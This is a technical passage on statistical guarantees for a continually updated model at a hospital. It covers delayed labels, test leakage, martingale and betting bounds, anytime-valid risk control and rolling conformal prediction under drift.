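If the hospital judged answers by what happened to the patients, instead of by an automatic check, labels could arrive weeks late. The updates remain predictable as long as each uses only labels that have already arrived, but the hospital must match each label to the right prediction. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) distinguishes the initial prediction, made when the case arrives, from the final one, made just before the label becomes available for an update. Neither uses the label, but the hospital should count the initial prediction because the doctor acted on it.

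Late labels can also distort the failure rate if failures are reported sooner than successes. Suppose 10 of 200 answers fail, doctors report failures within a week, and it takes a month to confirm that an answer was right. After one week, the hospital knows of 10 failures and no successes. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes storing cases in chunks until their labels are available. To avoid this distortion, the hospital should leave a chunk out of its failure rate until every label in it has arrived. It should also log when each case arrived, when it was scored, when its label arrived, and when an update first used that label.

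**A threshold chosen after seeing the day's results** is not predictable for that day. Even if 60 of 200 answers failed, the hospital could set the threshold just below the lowest score among the failures and report that nothing under the threshold failed. It could do this every day, with any model. The same threshold is predictable if the hospital adopts it for the next day. A locked file containing the threshold, time-stamped before the day's first question, would show which happened. Choosing which cases to audit needs the same care. Berti and colleagues prove that a c.i.d. sequence remains c.i.d. if the observer picks cases by a rule that decides on each one before seeing it.

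Test items that leak into the training data break the condition, because the model has already seen the next case. A complete list of training data would reveal the leak, but it would have to cover the original model's training data as well as the hospital's fine-tuning data. A search for exact copies can miss paraphrases. Testing on cases that did not exist when the hospital locked the version is safer, because comparing two time stamps is enough to show that the model was not trained on them. A doctor who asks in March what a colleague asked in January has not caused a leak, because repeated questions are part of the hospital's normal traffic. Reusing one test set to choose between successive versions causes a slower leak, because each choice passes some information about the test items to the next version.

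A vendor's unannounced change is the hardest case to audit. Suppose the hospital rents its model, and the vendor replaces it one Wednesday without notice. The hospital's records do not determine the new version. If the vendor finalized the new version before Wednesday's questions arrived, that version is still predictable with respect to a larger history that includes the vendor's actions, and each loss still measures the risk of the version in use. But the hospital no longer knows which version its results describe. If 18 of 900 answers failed before the change, that 2% failure rate applies to the old model.

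A version identifier on every response and a dated change log from the vendor would show when the change occurred. Without them, the hospital could send the same fifty questions every morning and compare the answers. A marked difference would suggest a new model, though the model could also change without altering these answers. If the vendor also trains on customers' data, the hospital needs each version's training cut-off date to confirm that the model had not seen the cases before answering them.

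## How a martingale gives a guarantee without exchangeable data

Predictable updates leave the hospital with a log of losses from a model that keeps changing, on cases that may drift. The log is still useful because of a simple fact about averages. Write $\ell_t$ for the loss in round t, between 0 and 1, and $R_t=E[\ell_t\mid\mathcal{F}_{t-1}]$ for its expected value given the history. The difference

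$$D_t=R_t-\ell_t$$

has conditional mean zero. This is true of any bounded sequence of losses, however the cases depend on one another.

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value, given the history, equals its current value. The running total $M_t=D_1+\dots+D_t$ is a martingale because the next difference adds zero on average, given the history. In a *supermartingale*, the expected next value is at most the current one. A gambler's wealth is a martingale if the odds are fair and a supermartingale if they are fair or worse.

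None of this requires predictable updates, but predictability affects what $R_t$ measures. If the hospital chooses the version before the question arrives, $R_t$ is the risk of that version. In the earlier example, the hospital logged whichever of two versions passed the check, so $R_t$ was 25% even though each version failed half the time.

### The average risk of the versions already run

To keep the sums simple, suppose that each round is one answer that the hospital releases and checks. After T rounds the hospital knows its average loss, and it wants to know the average of the conditional risks. The two differ by $M_T/T$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits this difference: with probability at least 1 − δ,

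$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}} .$$

For 1,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the margin is the square root of 2.996/2,000, or about 3.9 percentage points. If 30 of the 1,000 answers fail, the average conditional risk is at most 6.9%. To show that the average risk was below 5%, the hospital could have at most 11 failures. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 15,000 answers.

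The proof has four steps, and the second returns below.

1. Given the history, $D_t$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, from $R_t-1$ to $R_t$. Hoeffding showed that the conditional mean of $e^{\lambda D_t}$ is then at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, for any number λ.
2. The process $L_t=\exp(\lambda M_t-t\lambda^2/8)$ is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1, so its mean never exceeds 1.
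3. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So, for positive λ, $M_T$ is below $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda+T\lambda/8$ with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/T}$ makes this limit as small as possible. Dividing by T gives the margin.

Hoeffding's inequality for independent data has exactly the same margin, so the hospital's bound is no wider even though the model can change and the cases can depend on one another. However, the bound now applies to the average of up to a thousand different risks, rather than to the single risk of a frozen model on a fixed distribution. That average can be low even if the risk was high for a week.

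Published versions of the bound differ in their constants. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, gives a margin of $\sqrt{(2/T)\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is twice as wide and comes to 7.7 points here. It is wider because it allows each $D_t$ to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, although, given the history, $D_t$ must lie in an interval half that long.

### From many versions to one

The classical use of this bound is *online-to-batch conversion*. An online learning algorithm updates its model after every case, but its user often wants a single finished model whose risk on future cases is known. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, derived such models from the record of an online run. They assume that the cases are i.i.d., so each version's risk stays the same after the run. The average in the bound is then the average risk of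 T models that the user still has and could deploy.

If the outputs are numbers and the loss is convex, as squared error is, the user can average the predictions of all T versions. By Jensen's inequality, the combined model's risk is at most the average of their risks. Written clinical answers cannot be averaged, and a pass-or-fail loss is not convex. Even then, at least one of the T versions has a risk no higher than the average.

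To choose a version, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues score each one on the cases that arrived after the algorithm produced it. They add a penalty that is larger when there are fewer such cases, and pick the version with the lowest total. They don't need a separate validation set, because each case tests the earlier versions and trains the later ones. A version produced yesterday has been scored on far fewer cases than one from the first week, which has months of them, so it needs a much lower score before the penalty to be picked.

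Their average leaves out the final version, the only one that has learned from all T cases, because no case arrived afterwards to test it. A hospital would normally deploy that version.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives the same kind of guarantee using the fact that each version depends only on past samples, though it too assumes the samples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) extends the approach to dependent data.

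### A bound for every round at once

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound holds for one value of T chosen in advance. If the hospital looks every evening and stops when the figure is favourable, it gives chance many opportunities to mislead it. *Ville's inequality*, from Jean Ville's work of 1939, covers all rounds together. For a nonnegative supermartingale $W_t$ that starts at 1,

$$P(W_t\ge 1/\delta\ \text{ for some } t)\le\delta .$$

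The proof treats $W_t$ as the wealth of a gambler who quits on first reaching 1/δ. The gambler starts with 1 and never plays a round with a positive expected gain, so expected wealth stays at or below 1. Let p be the probability that the gambler has quit by round n. Wealth is at least 1/δ after quitting and is never negative, so expected wealth at round n is at least p/δ. Hence p is at most δ. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is also at most δ.

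The hospital can apply Ville's inequality to the process $L_t$ from step 2. If it keeps the λ that suits 1,000 rounds, it gets a margin that holds at all rounds at once with 95% confidence.

| Answers released | Margin at one date fixed in advance | Margin at every date at once, tuned to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 21.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |

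At 1,000 answers the stronger statement needs no wider a margin, but at other dates the hospital's margin is wider than a guarantee for that date alone would need. With a single λ the margin also never falls below 1.9 points. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes the standard remedy, which is to average the supermartingales for many values of λ. The average is also a supermartingale, and a suitable mixture gives a margin that shrinks to zero. The best possible rate is slower than for a fixed date by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log\log t}$. This hardly matters in practice, since $\log\log t$ is only about 5.2 when $t$ is the number of atoms in the universe.

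### Betting against a failure rate

Hoeffding's limit allows for the most variable losses possible, which occur at a failure rate of 50%, so it is looser than necessary when failures are rare. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get tighter results by building the supermartingale directly, as the wealth of someone who bets against a hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 5%, meaning that $R_t\ge 0.05$ in every round. The hospital starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

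$$1+\lambda_t\,(0.05-\ell_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the bet. With a bet of 0.5, a pass multiplies wealth by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. If the hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so wealth is a supermartingale. It is also an *e-process*, a running, nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and a hospital that reaches 20 can reject the hypothesis. (The error budget and the failure probability both happen to be 5% here. The first sets the multipliers and the second sets the target of 20.)

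It takes 122 straight passes to reach 20, since $1.025^{122}$ is about 20.3. A single failure cancels the gain from about 26 passes. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound would need 600 straight passes before its margin fell to 5 points.

With some failures, the waiting time depends on how fast the logarithm of wealth grows. At a true failure rate p, its expected change per answer is

$$(1-p)\ln 1.025+p\ln 0.525 .$$

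Dividing ln 20 by this figure gives the expected number of answers, apart from a small correction for overshoot. The table assumes a constant failure rate p, and its last two columns show the fastest-growing fixed bet, (0.05 − p)/(0.05 × 0.95).

| True failure rate | Typical change in wealth per answer, bet 0.5 | Average answers to reach 20, bet 0.5 | Best fixed bet | Average answers to reach 20, best bet |
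|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.8% | 167 | 0.84 | 122 |
| 2% | +1.1% | 266 | 0.63 | 248 |
| 4% | −0.2% | No finite average | 0.21 | About 2,660 |
| 5% | −0.9% | No finite average | 0 | Never |

At a 5% failure rate, wealth does not tend to grow. A stream with exactly 50 failures in 1,000 answers ends with a wealth of about 0.00016. *Expected* wealth is still 1, because a few lucky streams end with very large wealth. At 4% the hospital meets its contract, but a bet of 0.5 is too large to show it, because with that bet wealth tends to shrink when the failure rate is above about 3.7%. A smaller bet can show that the contract is met, but it takes more answers.

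Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, justify choosing bets by their growth with Leo Breiman's result that, as the target rises, the bet with the fastest growth also reaches it soonest on average. The hospital does not know p, but it can estimate p from earlier rounds and adjust the bet, as long as it fixes each bet before seeing the outcome. Otherwise it could bet 0.5 on every pass and nothing on every failure, and its wealth would never fall, however bad the model.

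When a hospital's wealth reaches 20, it has strictly shown only that the risk was below 5% in at least one round. For example, the earlier hospital with a 2% failure rate by day and 8% by night will soon reach 20 if it bets only on day answers, although its average risk is exactly 5%.

A constant bet supports a stronger conclusion. Let $a_i=1+0.5\,(0.05-R_i)$ be the expected multiplier in round i. Dividing the hospital's wealth by the product of the $a_i$ so far gives a martingale that starts at 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the average conditional risk up to some round is 5% or more, the $a_i$ up to that round average at most 1. Their product is then also at most 1, so the martingale is at least as large as the wealth. The chance that wealth ever reaches 20 at such a round is therefore at most 5%. So 122 straight passes at a constant bet show, with 95% confidence,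 that the average risk over those rounds was below 5%, even if the model changed after every answer.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas focus on estimating a mean. They play a separate betting game against each candidate value and keep the candidates against which wealth has stayed below 1/δ. The remaining values form a *confidence sequence*, which contains the true mean at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Every round must have the same conditional mean, but the data need not be independent or identically distributed. An adversary may choose each round's distribution after seeing the bets, provided that its mean stays the same. A model that improves or deteriorates violates this condition, so the hospital should rely on the one-sided test above. Betting can also test other kinds of hypotheses, including exchangeability.

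### The next version

All these bounds cover only versions that have already run, which is a serious limitation for a hospital that wants to know about its next release. Suppose its model answers 1,000 questions perfectly, and the hospital then replaces it, on a date set months earlier, with a version that always fails. The premises hold, because the losses are bounded and each version was in place before its questions arrived. The bounds are also correct even though the new version always fails, because they cover only the first 1,000 rounds, where the average conditional risk was zero, which is below 3.9%.

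A better analysis of the same log would not help. Suppose a second hospital keeps its perfect version. The two hospitals' logs are identical for the first 1,000 rounds, so any method that uses only the log must give both the same guarantee about round 1,001. The first hospital is certain to fail in that round, so a guarantee that holds for both must allow a failure rate of 100%, even though the second hospital is certain not to fail.

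The accumulated evidence can even hide the change. After 1,000 passes at a bet of 0.5, the hospital's wealth is about 53 billion. It would take 34 failures in a row to bring it below 20, and the overall failure rate would not exceed 5% until the 53rd failure. Resetting wealth to 1 at every update prevents this, but the hospital then has to gather new evidence for each version. A hospital that releases 200 answers a week and updates weekly would need 167 of them on average to certify a version with a 1% failure rate, so it would usually certify the version shortly before replacing it. At a 2% failure rate the average is 266, more than the hospital releases in a week.

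Any sensible hospital would test such a version before installing it, but relying on the test adds the premise that the test cases resemble the questions the new version will receive. A guarantee about the next version always needs some premise linking existing evidence to that version's risk. Another possible premise is a limit on how fast risk can change. If the conditional risk can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points per round, the risk in round 1,001 is at most about 5 points above the average over the previous 1,000. The hospital would have to add these 5 points to the 3.9-point margin, and it would need some reason to believe the limit.

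Even if the model never changes, a guarantee about its future risk needs an assumption linking past and future data when the distribution drifts. Zaichyk compares the loss recorded in each round with the risk the same model would have under the next round's distribution. The average gap has two parts. One is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as before. The other is bounded by the average distance the distribution moves per round, and more data does not reduce it if the drift continues at the same rate. Zaichyk proves that this second part is unavoidable in some well-behaved settings, and that the performance log may not reveal effects of this size. The result holds each model fixed while the distribution moves, so a hospital that also replaces the model has a further gap to account for.

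### Anytime-valid risk control

A guarantee about future cases is possible if the cases keep coming from one distribution and the model behind the scores stays the same. Xu and colleagues work mainly in this setting, and they let the operator improve its threshold as data arrive. With α for the error budget and δ for the failure probability, their *anytime-valid risk control* requires

$$P\big(\rho(\hat q_t)\le\alpha\ \text{ for all } t\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

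where $\hat q_t$ is the threshold in use after t cases and ρ(q) is the true risk of threshold q. For the hospital, ρ(q) could be the share of all questions that lead to a released failure, which can only rise as the threshold gets looser.

The hospital starts by withholding everything, which carries no risk. For each candidate threshold, it runs a separate betting game against the hypothesis that the threshold's risk is at least α. It moves to a looser threshold only when the wealth for that threshold, and for every stricter one, has reached 1/δ.

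Testing many thresholds at once requires no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the risk changes continuously with the threshold, and let q* be the loosest threshold with a risk of exactly α. Every unsafe threshold is looser than q*, so the hospital could adopt one only if the wealth for q* had also reached 1/δ. The hypothesis about q* is true, so by Ville's inequality the wealth for q* reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

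The betting tests described earlier concern the average of past risks, whereas this guarantee covers the threshold the hospital will use on its next question. This is possible because the distribution is fixed, so ρ(q) is a constant and earlier evidence about it remains valid.

Xu and colleagues also reduce the number of outcomes that need checking. Suppose doctors had to judge the hospital's answers and checked a random 30% of them. The hospital could count each failure they found as 1/0.3, or 3.3 failures, and each unchecked answer as none, which gives the right risk on average. With a bet of 0.15, wealth reaches 20 after 401 answers without a detected failure. Doctors would have checked about 120 of those answers, so random checking saves almost no labour compared with the 122 straight passes above. The saving comes from checking more often where the outcome is hard to predict. In simulations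 and on the ImageNet collection of photographs, Xu and colleagues compared policies that used a model's own predictions to decide which outcomes to check more often with random checking and with checking everything. For the same number of labels, the prediction-based policies came closer to the best safe threshold, and violations stayed below the allowed 5% of trials.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) obtains the same kind of guarantee without running a game for each threshold. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the operator takes the least cautious setting whose average loss on the calibration cases is at most α minus a correction. The paper's correction makes the guarantee valid at every calibration size at once. With α and δ both at 5% and 1,000 calibration cases, it is about 2.5 points, so the hospital would need a setting with at most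 about 2.5% failures on those cases. The correction for a calibration size fixed in advance is 2.1 points, and the usual conformal correction, which guarantees only the average over calibration sets, is 0.1 points. Most of the correction therefore comes from seeking assurance about one's own calibration set, and validity at every size adds only 0.4 points. The drawback is that with fewer than 138 cases, the method returns only the most cautious setting.

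Hultberg and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that no fixed schedule of corrections can shrink faster than $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$ and remain valid at every size. With a faster schedule, the risk would almost certainly exceed α infinitely often. If an operator recalibrates with each new case but uses the correction for a single fixed size, its risk will therefore eventually exceed α.

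The results differ in how much they let the cases and the model change.

| Result | What it bounds | Cases | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | Average risk of past versions, at one date | May drift and depend on the past | May change predictably |
| Betting at a constant bet | Average risk of past versions, whenever wealth reaches the target | May drift and depend on the past | May change predictably |
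| Confidence sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | A constant mean loss, at every date | May change if the conditional mean loss does not | May change if the conditional mean loss does not |
| Online-to-batch conversion of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Future risk of one chosen or averaged model | i.i.d. | Changes during the run, then fixed |
| Xu and colleagues | Future risk of every threshold used | i.i.d. | Fixed |
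| Hultberg and colleagues | Future risk of every setting used | i.i.d., or a shift with known weights | Fixed |

Khosravi and Huo, whose own certificate for a fine-tuned model adds conditions on stability and drift, list the method of Xu and colleagues among those that tolerate non-exchangeable data and an updated model. This is correct for the wealth process, which remains a supermartingale as long as the threshold's conditional risk is at least α in every round, but it overstates the guarantee about thresholds. If the hospital certifies a threshold in January and fine-tunes its model in February, the same threshold may release different answers, and January's wealth is evidence about the old answers. Hultberg and colleagues name online model updates as future work.

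## Exchangeable data with a changing model: rolling conformal prediction

Martingale bounds cover only the model versions that have already run, because they assume no link between past and future cases. If the cases are exchangeable, that assumption provides a link, and the hospital can use *rolling conformal prediction*, which Cheng and colleagues published in September 2026, to make a guarantee about its next case even if the model changes after every case.

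When a case arrives, the current version of the model scores it, and the model may train on it only afterwards. To decide whether a candidate answer belongs in the next prediction set, the operator compares it with every earlier case. For each one, the version that scored it on arrival also scores the candidate, and the operator records which score is higher.

Write $Z_i$ for case i (a question with its correct answer), $s_i$ for the score function built from the first i − 1 cases, and z for the new question paired with a candidate answer. The prediction set after n rounds is

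$$C_n=\Big\{z:\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{s_i(z)>s_i(Z_i)\}<(1-\alpha)(n+1)\Big\},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A candidate drops out if it has the higher score in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n comparisons. If the model never changed, this would be the split conformal set. Because one version supplies both scores in each comparison, an update that doubles every score has no effect here, although it would ruin a threshold carried over from the old version.

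Suppose the hospital predicts how many days a patient will stay. Its model predicts the average of all earlier stays, starting from a guess of 10 days, and the score is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual stay. With α at one third and five rounds, a candidate drops out if it has the higher score at least four times.

| Round | Prediction | Actual stay | Score of actual stay | Score of candidate 14 | Score of candidate 16 |
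|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 4 (higher) | 6 (higher) |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 4 (higher) | 6 (higher) |
| 4 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 5 (higher) |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 2 (higher) | 4 (higher) |

The candidate of 14 days has the higher score three times and stays in the prediction set, while 16 days has the higher score four times and is excluded. Checking every other value the same way gives a prediction set of 7 to 15 days.

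After round 5 the model predicts 11.8 days, but this newest version isn't used to build the set because it hasn't been tested on any case yet. The guarantee therefore applies to the set, which may not contain the newest version's prediction. The hospital also has to keep its old versions and run them on every new candidate. Weekly updates produce about 52 versions a year, while updating after every case produces as many versions as cases.

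### A guarantee of 1 − 2α

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the cases are exchangeable and each version of the model uses only earlier cases, the prediction set contains the correct answer to case n + 1 with probability at least 1 − 2α, for any n fixed in advance. This holds even if the versions get better, get worse, or have nothing in common. An operator who aims for 90% coverage by setting α at 10% is therefore guaranteed at least 80%. Guaranteeing 90% requires setting α at 5% and accepting larger sets.

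The guarantee is weaker than the usual 1 − α because a changing model does not put the cases in a single order. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sports league to explain the same factor of two in a related method, cross-conformal prediction. Suppose ten teams all play one another. If a stronger team always beats a weaker one, only four teams can win six or more of their nine games. But if team A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, then seven teams can win six games if each of them beats three of the other six and all seven beat the bottom three. Such cycles can also arise in rolling conformal prediction, because different versions of the model decide different comparisons.

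### The proof for independent cases

The proof is short if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no two scores tie. When n = 99 and α = 0.1, the set misses the next case if version i gives that case a higher score than case i for at least 90 of the 99 values of i.

1. Let $p_i$ be the chance, once case i has arrived, that the next case will beat it. Version i was in place before either case arrived, so their scores are two independent draws from one distribution. Hence $p_i$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
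2. This holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the 99 values are independent of one another. Later cases have no effect on a comparison between case i and the next case, so $p_i$ is still the right probability after all 99 have arrived.
3. Pick the 19 rounds with the smallest $p_i$. A missed case fails to beat at most nine of the 99, so it must beat at least ten of these 19. This is the pigeonhole step.
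4. The smallest of 99 independent uniform values is 1/100 on average, the next smallest 2/100, and so on. The 19 smallest add up to 1.9 on average, which is therefore the expected number of these 19 cases that the next case beats.
5. By Markov's inequality, the chance of beating ten or more is at most 1.9/10, or 19%.

In general the argument gives a miss probability of at most 2α − 1/(n + 1), slightly below 2α. Step 1 depends on predictable updates. If version i had trained on case i, it would tend to give that case too low a score, and the next case's score would exceed it too often.

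With a frozen model, a case that beats a high-scoring case also beats every case below it. The set therefore misses the next case exactly when that case beats the one with the tenth smallest $p_i$, which has an average chance of 10/100. This nesting no longer holds when the model changes. In the most harmful arrangement, the next case could beat exactly ten of the 19 in 19% of deployments and none in the rest, which still gives the expected number of 1.9.

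### Why exchangeable cases need another argument

Exchangeable cases can carry information about one another. In the earlier example of a known list of a hundred cases in random order, the first 99 cases determine the last one and therefore the result of every comparison. Each value $p_i$ was a correct probability when its case arrived, but it stops being correct once all 99 cases are known. The proof fails because it needs all 99 to find the 19 smallest values.

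The general proof works with the quantity

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of rounds in which the next case does not beat case } i}{n+1}.$$

The set contains the correct answer exactly when p is above α. With a frozen model, p is an ordinary p-value, so it is at or below α with probability at most α. With a changing model, Cheng and colleagues show that p has a weaker property, which they call an ordering of distributions: for every convex function f that never increases, the mean of f(p) is at most the mean of f(U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. This is enough to prove the theorem. One such function is f(t) = max(2 − t/α, 0), which is at least 1 whenever t is at or below α and has mean 2α under the uniform distribution. So the chance that p is at or below α is at most 2α.

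The proof of the ordering is by induction on the number of cases. Given the first case and the unordered collection of all the cases, the remaining cases are still exchangeable, so the ordering holds for their comparisons by the induction hypothesis. Adding the first comparison is most likely to break the ordering when it rises and falls with the others, and a direct calculation shows that the ordering holds even then.

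*Testing with p\*-values* (Wang, 2020) calls a quantity with this property a $p^*$-value, and proves that the $p^*$-values are exactly the averages of ordinary p-values, however those depend on one another. This suggests another method with the same guarantee. The hospital could use each old version to run split conformal prediction on all the cases that arrived after that version was built, and average the resulting p-values. Cheng and colleagues point out that such an average puts more weight on recent cases, which makes the effective sample smaller.

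Wang also proves that if a cut-off is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2α, a $p^*$-value is at or below it with probability at most α. A hospital could therefore get the full 1 − α coverage under arbitrary updates by drawing a fresh cut-off for each case, between 0% and 20% if α is 10%. But the size of each set would then depend partly on chance, and a cut-off near zero would keep almost every candidate. Wang considers such randomisation undesirable, and doctors would probably also object to getting different sets for the same question.

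### When the factor of two is real

No better general guarantee exists when the cut-off is fixed at α. Cheng and colleagues construct an example in which each case is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In odd rounds, the score is the number itself. In even rounds, numbers below 0.81 keep the same score, but the order above 0.81 is reversed, so 0.81 gets the highest score and 1 gets a score of 0.81.

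A case at 0.95 ranks above 95% of past cases in odd rounds and 86% in even rounds, for an average of 90.5%, and every case above 0.81 has the same average. With α at 10%, the prediction set eventually excludes all of these cases, so coverage tends to 81%. Either score function alone would give 90%. Coverage falls short even though the updates do not depend on the data. The two functions differ only in which unusual cases they rank as most unusual, but the alternation between them never ends. Other constructions in the paper produce any limiting coverage above 1 − 2α, up to 100%.

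Coverage returns towards 1 − α if the versions come to agree on the order of cases. Suppose that, from round m on, a version ranks two random cases differently from some fixed reference ordering with average probability at most ν. For independent, identically distributed cases, coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha\,\frac{n+1}{n-m+2}-2\sqrt{\nu}.$$

With 10,000 cases, α at 10% and m at 1,000, disagreement on one pair in 10,000 gives a guarantee of 86.9%. The square root makes this condition hard to meet. If the versions disagree with the reference on more than about one pair in 500, the bound falls below the 80% that holds without any stability.

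Only the order of the scores matters, so their values may keep changing. But even small changes can produce many reversals in that order if many cases are nearly tied.

Related methods need a milder kind of stability. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) shows that a leave-one-out method reaches its target coverage, with slightly widened intervals, if removing one training case rarely changes predictions for new cases by much. A model can meet that condition every week and still change a lot over a year. Rolling conformal prediction, by contrast, needs the ordering to settle, which is unlikely at a hospital that keeps retraining its model because medicine keeps changing.

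### A bound at every round

The 1 − 2α guarantee is an average over possible histories. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that guarantees for an operator's own calibration data have mostly concerned a single time. For independent, identically distributed cases, Cheng and colleagues prove a version that covers the operator's own data at all times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of missing the next case, given everything seen so far, is at most

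$$2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((n+1)^2/\delta\big)}{\alpha^2(n+1)}}\qquad\text{for every } n.$$

The hospital may therefore look at its data before deciding when to use the set. The table gives the bound for α = 10% and δ = 5%, next to the corresponding bound for one date fixed in advance.

| Cases so far | Highest miss rate, one fixed date | Highest miss rate, every date at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44.5% | 85.4% |
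| 100,000 | 27.7% | 42.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 27.8% |

Below about 6,400 cases, the bound for every date exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. At 200 answers a week, the hospital would need more than seven months to reach that number and almost a year to reach the first row. The result matters more for models that train on millions of cases.

### Experiments

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues simulated linear regression with 200 input variables and refitted the model by least squares after every case. They ran 100 independent streams of 40,000 cases each. Least squares is unstable around case 200, where the number of cases equals the number of variables. Coverage at the end of the streams was still very close to the target at all four levels tested (60%, 80%, 90% and 95%). However, the first 200 rounds supply only 0.5% of the final comparisons, so the unstable period could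 have little effect on final coverage.

They then compared the method with split conformal prediction on 400 streams of up to 5,000 cases. The split method either trained on the first 1,000 cases and calibrated on the rest, or always trained on the first half. Coverage was similar, and the rolling sets became substantially narrower as data accumulated. By the end, though, there was limited room for improvement, because with 200 variables and 1,000 training cases, estimation error makes prediction errors only about 12% larger than the noise. Even perfect knowledge of the coefficients would shorten the intervals by only about 11%. The saving could be larger for a model that is still improving quickly.

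The logistic regression experiment used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each case. The model sorted cases with ten input variables into five classes, over 100 streams of 10,000 cases each. Coverage was again close to the target for three step-size schedules and two kinds of score, even though the model fluctuated during training.

Finally, they trained a small neural network on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, using each image once, and measured coverage on 1,000 test images. They call the result "reasonable". A single training run cannot test a guarantee that averages over training runs, and at 90% coverage, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about one percentage point.

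All three experiments used conditions that favour a stable model. The least-squares fit changes less as data accumulate, and the gradient methods used steps that shrank, on MNIST by a factor of about 13. The cases were also exchangeable because they came from a simulation or a random shuffle. These results make it reasonable to expect 1 − α coverage in ordinary training runs that converge. They provide little evidence about models whose owners keep changing them in new ways, or about data from live users.

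### A language model that keeps changing

Cheng and colleagues also describe, but do not test, a continually updated language model. Each case is a prompt with its response, and the score is the average surprise per token of the response. A token is a word or part of a word, and its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current version of the model gives it. After scoring a case, the operator may change the model in any way.

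The hospital would need a correct response for every logged question, including questions the model declined to answer. Nobody can list all possible free-text answers, so in practice the prediction set would filter a list of candidates.

The larger difficulty is that prompts and responses must remain exchangeable while the model changes. This is plausible if neither depends on the model. Suppose the hospital runs every new laboratory report through the model, and specialists write the reference answers without seeing its output. Updating the model then cannot affect the reports or the reference answers.

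The premise fails if doctors produce the reference answer by editing the model's draft, because that answer then depends on which version wrote the draft, even if the questions never change. It also fails if people ask different questions after seeing the answers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two models that each write a usable email for 90% of routine requests. The newer model writes an excellent draft 80% of the time, and the older one does so 10% of the time. Users who get an excellent draft try something difficult next, those who get a merely usable one make another routine request, and the rest leave. Difficult requests then make up one ninth of the second round under the older model and eight ninths under the newer. The newer model succeeds on 72% of requests in that round, compared with 83% for the older one, although it is at least as good on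 both kinds of request.

In one real case, Jackson and colleagues deliberately train Cursor's coding model on reactions to the version now in use, or one very close to it. In their comparison of versions, users of the retrained model sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Those messages are also prompts, so the update changed the stream of cases. At one point the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and such a question largely determines what the user writes next.

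Prompts can also change for reasons unrelated to updates. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divides the opening messages of conversations with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 into twelve periods. It compares a model fine-tuned on prompts from the early periods with one fine-tuned on prompts up to and including the test period. In one test, with a gap of four periods, the model with older data lost 53% of head-to-head comparisons and won about 30%. Prompts differed even more between regions than over time. Regional differences alone do not break exchangeability, because a steady random mix of regions is still exchangeable, but a change in the mix does.

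### How much drift the guarantee tolerates

An appendix to the paper on rolling conformal prediction drops the assumption of a common distribution. If the cases are independent and case i has distribution $P_i$, coverage is at least

$$1-2\alpha-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_{TV}(P_i,P_{n+1}),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between two distributions. If every past case came from a distribution at distance 0.05 from the present one, a guarantee of 80% would fall to 70%. In Li's example, the mix of requests moves by at least 0.78 between the two models. Right after a switch, the bound would be below zero and so say nothing.

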